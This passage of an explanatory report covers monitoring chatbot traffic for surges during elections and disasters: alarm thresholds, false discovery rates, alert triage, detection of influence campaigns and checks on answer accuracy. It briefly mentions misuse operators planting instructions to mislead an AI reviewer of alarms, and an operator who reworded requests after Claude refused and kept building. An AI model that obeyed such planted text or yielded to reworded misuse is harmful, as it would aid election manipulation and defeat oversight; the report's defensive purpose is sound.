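If every later p-value is also over its limit, the method raises four alarms. One is for the series at rank 2, because the p-value at rank 4 is within its limit.

The price is sensitivity. Suppose the counts follow a bell curve, and each of the day's ten events is just large enough for the fixed threshold to catch it 80% of the time. Different rules would then give roughly these results:

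| Rule | Real events caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Every series past the 1% threshold | 8 | 120 |
| The 20 most extreme series | 5 or 6 | 14 or 15 |
| False discovery rate of 50% | 4 | 4 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 1 or 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| Past the 1% threshold two days running | 6 | 1 |

Researchers commonly accept that 10% of alarms will be false, but a limit that strict would miss most moderate events here. If an operator only has to spend ten minutes on each alarm, it is more sensible to accept that half will be false. Any of these rules would catch an event as large as Election Day.

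The p-values also have to be accurate for very rare outcomes. With a seven-day baseline, a threshold of three standard deviations produces about 11 times as many false alarms as the bell curve predicts, so p-values from the bell curve would let through far more of them than the chosen rate allows.

Large events can also cause false alarms in unrelated series. If an election raises 300 of the 12,000 series, the method applies a looser threshold to the rest, and at a rate of 10% about 32 unrelated series would also set off alarms. The overall proportion of false alarms would be correct, but an analyst looking for a flood would have to find it among those 32. Analysts can avoid this by using the election forecast to calculate p-values for the election topics, or by running the method on those topics separately.

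#### Repeating the test every day

The guarantee applies to one day's list, and an operator makes a new list every day. If nothing happens for a month and the operator uses a daily rate of 10%, there will be false alarms on up to about three of the 30 days. Every alarm that month will be false, so anyone who acts on the first one will be wrong, however small the daily rate. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no detector that eventually raises a false alarm can avoid this problem.

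Their alternative, "error over patience", divides the error rate by the expected length of monitoring. An operator who wants a false discovery rate of at most 10% over periods that average 30 days would set the limit at 0.1/30, or about 0.0033 a day. A stricter guarantee with no end date is possible, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that its threshold keeps rising, so a change that comes late can take very long to detect. Controlling the rate day by day is probably good enough for a team that reads a list each morning, as long as nobody assumes that a lone alarm in a quiet week is 90% certain to be real.

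### Combining series and waiting for confirmation

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to monitor fewer series. Merging 60 regions into six would leave 1,200 series and about 12 false alarms a day at 99% specificity, but local events would be harder to detect.

A monitoring system can also keep the series separate and combine their evidence. *Methodological challenges to multivariate syndromic surveillance*, a study of Swiss animal health data, lists several ways to do this, including Fisher's method, which merges several p-values into one. If questions about evacuation, power cuts and road closures each have a p-value of 5% in the same region, the combined p-value is about 0.6%. The formula assumes that the three series vary independently. A fault in the labeler that inflated all three would break that assumption and look like strong evidence of a disaster.

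Requiring agreement between sources can remove most false alarms. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* tested warnings of COVID-19 outbreaks in US counties. A simple method gave 617 false alarms, and a method that combined several sources gave 110. But the study's count of "warnings with an increase" also fell, from 252 to 36, so the combined method gave fewer warnings of both kinds.

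*A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* describes another option, which is to raise an alarm only after the signal has passed the threshold on a set number of consecutive days. A two-day rule looks best in the comparison above, with six real events and one false alarm. Those figures assume that each day's random variation is independent of the day before, which is optimistic for topics in the news. It also can't catch anything that lasts only one day. With hourly counts, an operator could require two consecutive hours for urgent topics and two days for the rest.

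### Starting from what the team can read

Under all these rules, the number of alerts varies from day to day while the number of analysts stays the same. The operator can instead cap alerts at the number the analysts have time to review. For example, a team with 200 minutes a day can review 20 alerts at ten minutes each, so the system ranks the alerts and passes on the top 20.

The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects US public health data, has done this since April 2023. *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group receives 3 to 4 million data points a day, and that older methods gave 14,000 to 20,000 of them the same top priority. The new method groups related regions, such as counties served by the same hospitals. It records the most extreme value in each group on each day of a four-week window,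 then ranks new values against those extremes. A series that is always erratic therefore reaches the top only when its values are unusual for that series.

Experts read the top 20 to 25 values a day and found ones worth investigating 9.1 times as fast as in the earlier weekly manual review. That review used no detector, so the comparison overstates how much the new method helped. In a fairer one-week test, Joshi and colleagues had experts review ten values chosen at random from the top of an older ranking and the ten highest from the new one. The new ranking yielded four times as many worth investigating. The test doesn't show how many important values ranked below the cutoff.

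A chatbot operator will want to rank alerts by seriousness as well as by statistical surprise. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested ranking rules on eight sets of security alerts, most of them from test networks. Ranking by severity alone put a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 72% of the time on average. Adding four other clues raised this to 92%. An alert ranked higher if many alerts hit the same computer or user at about the same time, if those alerts were of different kinds, if its kind was rare, and if it didn't recur at regular intervals.

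With 120 false alarms in the queue, a typical true alarm would have about 34 false ones above it under the severity ranking and about 10 under the combined ranking. Most of these clues are easy to apply to questions users ask AI models. Simultaneous rises in questions about evacuation, insurance and missing pets in one county point to a disaster more clearly than a large rise in any one of them. A rise that recurs every Sunday evening can go to the bottom of the queue.

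A fixed budget of 20 alerts a day doesn't change with events, so analysts read 20 false alarms on a quiet day and may miss a real one ranked twenty-first on a terrible day. Alerts on a small set of topics, such as suicide or an active evacuation, should bypass the ranking and always reach a person. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*, which describes a US surveillance system, treats detectors mainly as a way to direct the attention of limited staff. The system's successful users don't act on an alarm without other evidence.

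### Whether to lower thresholds during an event

During a hurricane or an election, a missed problem can do more harm than usual, which strengthens the case for a lower threshold like the one in the tsunami template. Health agencies take a similar approach to mass gatherings. For the 2000 Olympics, Sydney set up temporary surveillance in emergency departments, venue clinics and cruise ships used as hotels, according to *Should cities hosting mass gatherings invest in public health surveillance and planning?* The paper recommends earlier or more sensitive warning for specific risks planners have already identified.

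The objection is that reviewers are already overloaded. An event produces more real alarms, many of them unimportant. *Syndromic surveillance and its utilisation for mass gatherings* describes a rise in emergency visits for alcohol intoxication around the opening ceremony of the 2012 London Olympics. The signal was real but hardly needed an investigation. If the findings on clinicians apply to analysts, each additional alert also makes them less likely to respond properly to the others.

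Lowering the threshold for a few topics and raising it for the rest answers much of this objection. Suppose ten of the 200 topics concern the event. Cutting their specificity from 99% to 90% raises their false alarms from 6 to 60 a day. Raising the specificity for the other 190 topics to 99.7% cuts their false alarms from 114 to 34 a day, so the total falls from 120 to 94. For events of the size assumed earlier, sensitivity rises from 80% to about 97% on the ten topics and falls to about 66% on the others.

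If half of the day's ten real events concern those ten topics, the operator catches about 0.9 more of those events and about 0.7 fewer of the others. The total caught hardly changes, so the trade makes sense only if a miss on the chosen topics is much worse. Each additional event caught on those topics also brings more than 60 extra false alarms, which take over ten hours to review. That much review may be reasonable for finding wrong evacuation advice, but it is too much for most election questions. The operator can schedule extra reviewers for an election because its date is known, but has to keep reviewers on call for disasters.

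### AI models as first reviewers

An AI model can read every alarm and pass on only those that seem to matter. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* tested a simpler version in public health, training several statistical classifiers to predict the decisions staff at the English service made about alarms. The service's records cover 67,505 alarms between August 2013 and October 2015. Staff issued an alert for 62 of them and chose to monitor another 380.

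The researchers' preferred classifier would have forwarded 864 alarms, a little over 1% of the total. It labeled 32 of the 62 alerts correctly, marked 22 for monitoring and dismissed eight. A different version dismissed only two of the alerts but forwarded 1,266 alarms. A first review is meant to avoid losing anything important, so the extra 400 alarms over two years would be well worth reading.

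These results overstate what a machine could do alone. The classifiers used the scores that analysts had given each alarm and whether an analyst had called in a consultant epidemiologist, so people had already done much of the review. The staff's decisions also served as the correct answers, though nobody knows how many of the dismissed alarms were real.

Language models can investigate alarms themselves, and security researchers have tested them on this. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96. Claude recognized all 50 real attacks and 46 of the 50 false alarms. If Claude's rates held for the 128 alarms in the chatbot example, people would receive all eight real ones and about ten false ones.

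But half of the alerts in that test were real, a far higher share than on a normal day. On a smaller set with five real attacks and 30 false alarms, each model found four of the five attacks. That result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 28% to 99%, so it provides very little information about how often the models miss real attacks, which are the errors that matter most.

In a larger study, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the number of missed attacks depended heavily on how the model was used. The study tested five approaches on 1,247 security alerts, all using the older model GPT-4.1. When simply asked for a verdict, the model dismissed 91 real attacks, and all five approaches missed the same 26. The study's own system, AIDA, which looked up evidence about four times per alert, caught 86 of the 91 and 23 of the 26, and missed seven attacks in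 total. It cost about 11 cents an alert, or $14 a day for 128 alarms. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the 26 shared misses are a reason not to use several versions of one model to check each other.

A reviewer for chatbot alarms could make mistakes that these tests don't cover. Like a labeler, it could mistake news from after its training for fiction, unless it searched the web first. If it reads users' messages, people running a misuse campaign could also try to mislead it by writing in their messages that the conversations are harmless. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring a language model's resistance to such planted instructions before relying on it.

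People should therefore keep checking a random sample of the alarms that the model dismisses, without knowing that it dismissed them. The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the model dismisses 110 alarms a day and analysts check ten of them. If they find nothing real in 30 days, as many as 1% of the dismissed alarms could still be real, or about 33 in the month. If they checked 30 a day and still found nothing, that upper limit would fall to about 11. The operator can find mistakes sooner by also checking every dismissed alarm about the most dangerous topics, but only the random sample gives an estimate of how many real events the model misses overall.

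## Finding out what an alert means

An alert establishes only that a number is unusually high. Someone still has to find out why, since a rise in voting questions could come from a court ruling, a fault in the labeler or one person with a script. Four checks will separate most causes, in this order:

1. Is the rise an artifact of the product or the measurement?
2. Does an outside event explain it?
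3. What are people asking within the topic?
4. Is it many people or a few linked accounts?

The early checks take the least effort and don't require access to conversations. They also prevent wasted work, because there is no point in studying what people ask about a topic that grew only because someone changed its definition. When a delay could lead to deaths, as during a tsunami warning, an analyst should read the questions first and look for artifacts afterward.

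### Ruling out an artifact

| Possible cause | How it usually looks | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeled topic | A sudden step, often with a matching fall in a neighboring topic | Label the same conversations with the old question |
| Product launch | Many unrelated topics move on the same day | Compare users who have the new feature with those who don't |
| Outage | Total traffic falls, and shares shift toward the users who can still connect | Compare counts with shares |
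| New customer | One organization accounts for nearly all the growth | Recalculate without that organization |
| Automated traffic | Near-identical requests arrive at a steady pace, day and night | Count distinct accounts and wordings |

Suppose voting conversations in a daily sample rise from 500 to 800, while the number of accounts having them rises only from 450 to 460. A few accounts probably produced most of the increase. The analyst then has to find out who runs those accounts, which might be a company testing a voting guide or a spam operation.

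An artifact can also coincide with a real event. In October 2024, a few weeks before the US election, Anthropic launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Tamkin and colleagues describe one Clio analysis of conversations in which Claude operated a computer and another of conversations about US politics. When an artifact and an event affect the same topic, the analyst can remove the artifact's effect and recalculate the rise. If relabeling alone added 20% to a topic that rose by 60%, the real rise is about 33% (1.6 divided by 1.2), which may still be above the alarm limit.

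### Matching the rise to an event

An analyst who searches the news after seeing an alert will nearly always find a story that seems to fit. A more convincing test is to work out where, when and in which languages questions would have increased if the story were the cause, and then check the data. A false rumor that polls in Arizona are closing early should increase questions about closing times much more in Arizona than in Ohio, in Spanish as well as English, starting when the rumor began to spread. If the increase began the night before the rumor did, or is just as large in Ohio, something else caused at least part of it.

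Location is the least reliable of these clues when someone is trying to hide. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the operators of both campaigns connected through VPNs, which make users appear to be somewhere else. But they wrote mainly in Russian and Persian, so their language was a better clue than their apparent location. Language is still a weak clue, because almost everyone who writes to a chatbot in Persian has nothing to do with propaganda.

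An alert is still worth investigating when no matching event turns up, because the cause may be something the news hasn't covered, or a homework assignment. In those cases, the users' questions are the best evidence of what caused it.

### Reading the questions within the topic

Anthropic has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each sampled conversation. An analyst can compare these answers with those for the same weekday a week earlier to see whether the mix of users' questions has changed. If "Are the polls still open?" has gone from 3% to 20% of election conversations, the alert is about polling hours, and someone should check what the model is telling people about them. If the mix hasn't changed, a general rise in interest is more likely.

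Clusters can then reveal requests that no fixed question covers. Before the 2024 election, Anthropic's staff reviewed clusters of political conversations and found many harmless ones, such as explanations of the US political system and help with academic data analysis. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff flagged some other clusters for a closer look. This often meant running Clio again, then doing a limited manual review and removing accounts if the review justified it.

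This approach protects privacy well because staff read conversations only after the summaries give them a reason to. It also guards against mistakes in the summaries. Tamkin and colleagues treat clusters as leads that need checking, and Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

### Counting the people behind the questions

The number of accounts is a good first estimate of the number of people, but it can be too high or too low. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic used Clio to find several accounts that were reselling access to Claude, so many people may have used each one. The person using an account may also not be its owner. One attacker in the 2026 report used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

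Similar wording and timing can reveal that separate accounts are coordinated. Clio once grouped a large number of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated, concluded that the accounts were engaged in coordinated abuse, and removed them.

The research version of Clio leaves out clusters below a minimum size, which would hide a lone propagandist, so the check on linked accounts has to use the restricted version that Anthropic keeps for safety work.

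### How this compares with English health surveillance

The English syndromic surveillance service also works in stages, with a scientist scoring each alarm before a consultant epidemiologist sees it. The service can choose to monitor an alarm without issuing an alert. This option would also be useful for a chatbot operator, provided the analyst sets a time to look again. If questions rose in one state without explanation, the analyst could wait two hours for more data, unless they concerned something urgent like evacuation routes.

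An epidemiologist can often wait for laboratory results, but no test can establish why someone asked a chatbot a question. However, a conversation contains much more detail than a count of fever calls, so a chatbot analyst may be able to tell within minutes that people are asking about one particular rumor.

The other main difference is deception. Chatbot users who break the rules have good reason to disguise their purpose and how many of them there are, which callers to a health line have little reason to do. The check on linked accounts therefore matters far more for a chatbot than for a health service.

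### Why misuse needs its own series

The total number of conversations about a topic can't show whether misuse has increased. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical chatbot that has a million conversations a day. It uses the shares that Anthropic found in October 2026, which were 0.51% for elections or voting and about 0.002% for violations of its election policies. It then shows a tenfold rise in election questions, on the assumption that all the violations fall within that topic.

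| | October | Surge, violations double | Surge, violations rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election conversations a day | 5,100 | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| Violating requests a day | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Violations per 1,000 election conversations | 3.9 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

If traffic rises tenfold and violations double, the violation rate falls to a fifth of its earlier level, but the harm doubles if each violation does the same damage as before. If violations also rise tenfold, the rate stays the same, which suggests that the surge brought in the usual proportion of violators. An operator needs the count to judge the harm and the rate to help explain it.

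A count of 20 violations a day varies randomly by about 4.5, so a jump to 40 would be easy to see, but only if the count covers all million conversations. Automated classifiers can check far more conversations than a sample includes. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes using them to flag violations, alongside a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse.

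Classifiers make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate rating of concern from 1 to 5. The two broadly agreed across clusters of conversations, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. If an event makes a wrongly flagged subject popular, the violation count will rise without any increase in misuse. An operator can check for this by separately rating a sample of the conversations flagged during the event.

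Changes to the rules also change the number of violations counted. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic lifted its blanket ban on personalized vote targeting by campaigns and banned networks of fake sites meant to sway search results and AI answers. A request that violated the rules in October might therefore be allowed in December, or vice versa. To compare 2026 with 2028, an operator would have to label both years' conversations under the same rules.

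Finally, the series counts requests, whether or not the model complied. Some users reword a request after a refusal. In one case in the 2026 report, Claude objected to parts of a project to manipulate Malaysian elections, and the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. A classifier that catches the blunt request but misses the milder one will record one violation and then nothing, just when the misuse starts to succeed. Counting refused and answered requests separately would help, as would checking what an account does after a refusal.

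### What is known about organized misuse

Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide in 2024, including warnings and, for some repeat violators, account bans. The violations mainly concerned ordinary campaigning, so the figure is a poor measure of covert influence.

An enforcement count also depends on how much abuse a company found and acted on, and so on its staff, tools and rules. Anthropic widened its election rules in May 2024 to address influence campaigns, voter targeting and impersonation, so even that year's total spans two sets of rules. The hypothetical chatbot above would receive 100 violating requests every five days, but that figure can't be converted into a number of enforcement actions, because one action may cover a single request or thousands and many violating requests lead to no action. Anthropic describes misuse during the 2026 midterms as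 rare, which fits its October figure, but a small number of requests can still include a serious campaign.

#### Anthropic's nine influence campaigns

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence campaigns among the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Campaign | Claude accounts | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | 1 | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner |
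| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 1 | Ongoing investigations in the region |
| Paid election manipulation in Malaysia | 1 | Internal detection |
| Russian state-media newsrooms | 4 | Internal detection |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | 3 | Internal investigation |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | 29 | Internal investigation |
| Iranian opposition group impersonating an activist | Not stated | Internal investigation |
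| Posts imitating public opinion in Kenya | 1 | Tip from OpenAI |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | 1 | Internal investigation |

Anthropic doesn't mention a rise in a topic's volume as the first sign of any of them, probably because a single conversation could produce many posts or headlines. The operator in Kenya asked for posts in batches of exactly 50, so one conversation could produce posts that seemed to come from 50 citizens. The one in Bangladesh produced at least 1,500 headlines in about 100 batches of 15. Even if all those batches had arrived on one day, they would have made up 0.01% of a million conversations.

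The French agency's network was much larger, with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. If each article took one conversation and the work was spread over 200 days, there would have been about 45 conversations a day. At October's share of 5.75%, a million conversations would include 57,500 that touched on politics, and that number would vary by about 240 by chance alone. The network would not have been noticeable in the political total, and probably not in most single languages either.

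These campaigns were easier to recognize by the form of their requests. Several operators reused long instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, or had software repeatedly request the same fixed format. Counting clusters of near-identical requests could reveal repetition that a count of political conversations couldn't. Clio's keyword case supports this, because the first clue was the size of one very specific cluster.

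A surge in voters' questions about an election may also come too late to rely on, because a campaign may have finished most of its writing by then. Anthropic says several campaigns were timed to national votes, but the Kenyan operator was already at work ahead of a general election due in 2027.

#### OpenAI's two campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian campaign and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk reports that they used ChatGPT for forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines. Antoniuk doesn't say how OpenAI discovered either campaign.

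A count of political questions would probably have missed the Russian influence operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign material. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also describes operatives using the chatbot to update their bosses. A labeler could easily classify such conversations as office work.

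The Iranian campaign would have been hard to see for a different reason. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the network posted more after the war between the US and Iran began. Ordinary users were presumably asking about the war as well, and their questions would have hidden a few extra requests sent by the network.

The harm these campaigns do also depends little on how many requests they make. Researchers rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases, and the ratings ranged from 1 to 4. It gave the French agency's thousands of articles a 2 and the Central African operation, which had a single account and a radio station, a 4. OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5, the highest rating of any campaign it has disrupted,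 though the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

All these cases come from companies that chose which ones to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel, so we can't use them to estimate how many campaigns went undiscovered or what proportion a volume statistic would catch. But they do show that a normal total is no evidence that a campaign is absent.

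### Questions about explosives after a bombing

Suppose a bomb explodes at a train station, and over the next six hours a chatbot receives 2,400 conversations about explosives, ten times the usual number. The detector correctly flags the increase, but the count doesn't show why people are asking. They might be following the news, afraid for their safety, or considering an attack of their own.

The first two checks are quick. Nobody has changed the product or the topic list, and the rise began within minutes of the explosion, in the language of the country where it happened. That connects the surge to the bombing but doesn't settle why people are asking. These are the differences an analyst might expect:

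| Evidence | News interest | Fear | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Wherever the bombing is in the news | Mostly near the station, or in cities that feel threatened | No clear pattern |
| Timing | Rises and fades with the coverage | Returns with each new scare | May have begun before the bombing |
| Content | What happened, who did it, how investigators work | Whether trains are safe, what to do about an abandoned bag | How to carry out an attack |
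| After the first answer | The user moves on | The user asks for reassurance | The user rewords a refused request |

The analyst then sorts the conversations with fixed questions, and people review everything flagged as a request for instructions. The invented results look like this:

| What users want | Usual six hours | After the bombing |
|---|---|---|
| News and explanations | 20 | 1,750 |
| Safety advice or reassurance | 10 | 434 |
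| Help with study, work or fiction | 206 | 206 |
| Instructions for making or using explosives | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 240 | 2,400 |

News interest and fear explain 99.7% of the increase. Requests for instructions have fallen from 1.7% of the topic to 0.4%, but their number has risen from four to ten. If the usual average is four, ten or more would occur by chance in only about 0.8% of periods, so the rise deserves attention.

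A classifier with 99.5% specificity would wrongly flag about one of the 236 harmless conversations in a usual period and about 12 of the 2,390 after the bombing. So without human review, the surge in news questions would have looked like a surge in people seeking instructions.

Counting accounts instead of requests could change the interpretation again. If the ten requests came from five accounts, and the usual four requests come from four accounts, the number of people has hardly changed, and chance would produce five or more accounts about 37% of the time. Some of those five people may also not be dangerous. Journalists and researchers tested ChatGPT within days of the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, and they may well test whether chatbots give out instructions after a bombing.

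Evidence of intent would be stronger if a user named a target, kept rewording the request after refusals, or had been asking before the bombing and showed no interest in it. Even these signs can mislead, and the topic alone is almost no evidence against a person. If one in 100,000 people asking about explosives planned an attack, a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be wrong about more than 99.9% of the people it flagged.

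The opposite mistake is also possible. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't determine what a user intends, that someone could spread a harmful project across several models, and that a system built to find patterns will miss a single extreme case. The analyst can close the alert as news interest and fear, and pass the 434 frightened conversations to the team that checks the model's safety advice. But the ten requests for instructions should still go to trained reviewers, whatever caused the surge, as should the four that arrive on an ordinary evening.

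## Responding during the event and checking the answers

A detector that counts questions can miss the harm done by wrong answers. Suppose a court moves a state's registration deadline on a quiet day in September. Fifty people ask a chatbot about the deadline, no more than usual, so the detector raises no alarm. But the model's answers don't reflect the ruling, and its error rate on that question has jumped from 2% to 80%, so forty people get the wrong date instead of one. The operator can find this out only by checking the answers.

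On Election Day, more of the harm comes from the number of questions. In October 2026, Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, found that 5.9% of answers about voting logistics from seven AI products could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline (Gardner 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). At that rate, a chatbot that gets 10,000 such questions on Election Day would give 590 misleading answers. The operator can't reduce the number of people asking, but cutting the error rate to 1% would reduce the misleading answers to 100.

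### Building an answer monitor

An operator can check answers by asking the model a fixed list of test questions every hour and comparing its answers with an official answer key. This doesn't require reading anyone's private conversations, but it covers only the questions someone thought of. The operator can also have an AI model grade a sample of real answers, which includes responses to follow-up questions and odd wording. The grader needs the same official key, or it will make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

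*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, used a procedure that an operator could copy. The researchers wrote complete answers from official sources before grading the chatbots' answers. A language model then flagged possible errors, and seven analysts gave each answer its final grade. They distinguished between answers that were wrong, answers that were out of date, and answers that were correct but left out a step a voter needed. These faults need different fixes. An outdated answer suggests that the model didn't search or found an old page, while an incomplete one may only need a link.

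The sample can be fairly small. If 6% of answers are normally wrong, 200 graded answers will contain about 12 errors. An alarm set at 20 errors would go off by chance about 2% of the time and would catch a doubling of the error rate about 84% of the time. But 200 answers spread over fifty states is only four per state, far too few to show that one state's deadline is wrong, so the fixed test questions have to catch those errors.

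### What independent tests found

Published error rates for the 2026 midterms range from 0% to 36%, mostly because the testers asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

The 0% error rate comes from *AI and Elections* (2026) by States United, a group that supports state election officials. In autumn 2025, the group collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it collected another 402 and found no factual errors. That is probably real progress, but the second round covered three states instead of six and included many Google results that had shrunk to lists of links, which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. Completeness was much worse, with ChatGPT leaving out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, largely because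 Arizona had so many candidates.

De la Fuente and colleagues tested six models in June 2026 with 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 12% were wrong or outdated and 16% were incomplete. Two answers from Meta's model wrongly put Election Day on November 4. The share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64%. The overall share was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. The study chose states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, which are the right states for an operator to test when preparing for an event, but its error rates are probably higher than a national average as a result.

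Innovating for the Public Good took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. In its October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings in NPR's report on the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

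For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county and analyzed more than 3,000 of the guides. Of these, 48% didn't name a congressional district. Of the guides that did, 22% named the wrong one, which is about 11% of all the guides. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were wrong least often, but only because they usually gave no district. If an operator tracks errors but not omissions, its figures could therefore improve even as its product becomes less useful.

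The highest error rate comes from a study by Forum AI. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This measure penalizes long answers, since each additional sentence could contain an error.

Claude did poorly in three of these tests, and because their designs differed, a quirk of wording is unlikely to explain the results. In an older test, reported in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, experts rated 130 answers from five models in 2024 and found about half inaccurate. The models have improved a great deal since then, but the tests can't show a trend because the questions and graders also changed.

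#### Why one test isn't enough

Around February 2, in the middle of States United's second round, Google's AI search began replacing written summaries of election information with lists of links. The summaries came back on some days that month and disappeared again. Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned the state's official election site, but none of the link lists recommended one in words. Results from a test finished on January 30 would have been out of date a week later.

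Repeated testing catches such changes. Sarah Cen and colleagues gave 12 models a survey of more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024, to follow the models' behavior through updates. Innovating for the Public Good planned to keep asking questions through Election Day, and then to ask about winners and legal disputes. An operator has even more reason to repeat its tests, because it changes its own product during the event, and each change can break something that worked.

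#### What clean test accounts miss

Most tests use a new account or a developer interface, but a real user's chatbot may remember months of conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) measured how this memory affects answers. Between October 31 and November 3, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension submit political questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated each answer's political slant on a seven-point scale. They were not told which answers had used memory.

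ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory was on both times, but with only two cases this would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The slant of the answers is better evidence of an effect. With memory on, it moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is very small, and the analysis is preliminary. But an average can hide large individual changes. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with it on.

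The low number of endorsements also applies only to single questions. In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed. An answer monitor should therefore include some accounts with long histories and some conversations where the user persists.

### Responses from lightest to heaviest

When the monitor raises an alert, the operator can choose among several responses. The lighter ones are quick and do little damage if the alert is mistaken.

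| Response | Example | What it can fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to an official source | Claude's election banner | Gives users somewhere to check | The wrong answer stays on the screen |
| Live data | Voting rules and vote counts in ChatGPT | Facts that differ by place or change by the hour | Covers only what the feed contains |
| Forced web search | Claude's searches on midterm questions | Events after the model's training | Brings in errors from the web |
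| Changed instructions | Claude's stated cutoff before the 2024 French election | One known mistake | Can affect unrelated answers |
| Restricted output | Cartoon-style images in ChatGPT | A format that is easy to misuse | Limits some legitimate requests |
| Refusal | Alexa's paused voter guides | Errors that nothing else has fixed | Leaves users without an answer |

#### Links and live data

When someone asks Claude.ai about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots, a banner points to TurboVote, a voter information service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. Developers can add a banner like this before anyone has confirmed an error, because it does no harm if the answer was right. But people may not follow it. In the Post's test, warnings and links often came below hundreds of words of confidently worded, partly wrong text. Jevin West, who co-founded a misinformation research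 center at the University of Washington, told the Post that such disclaimers have limited effect.

Developers can use live data to correct a model's answers. By October 20, ChatGPT was drawing on Democracy Works for registration rules, deadlines and voting locations, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). It also showed vote counts from the Associated Press after polls closed in the US and Brazil. In mid-October, Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to add Democracy Works' state-specific information to Claude's conversations, in addition to showing a banner.

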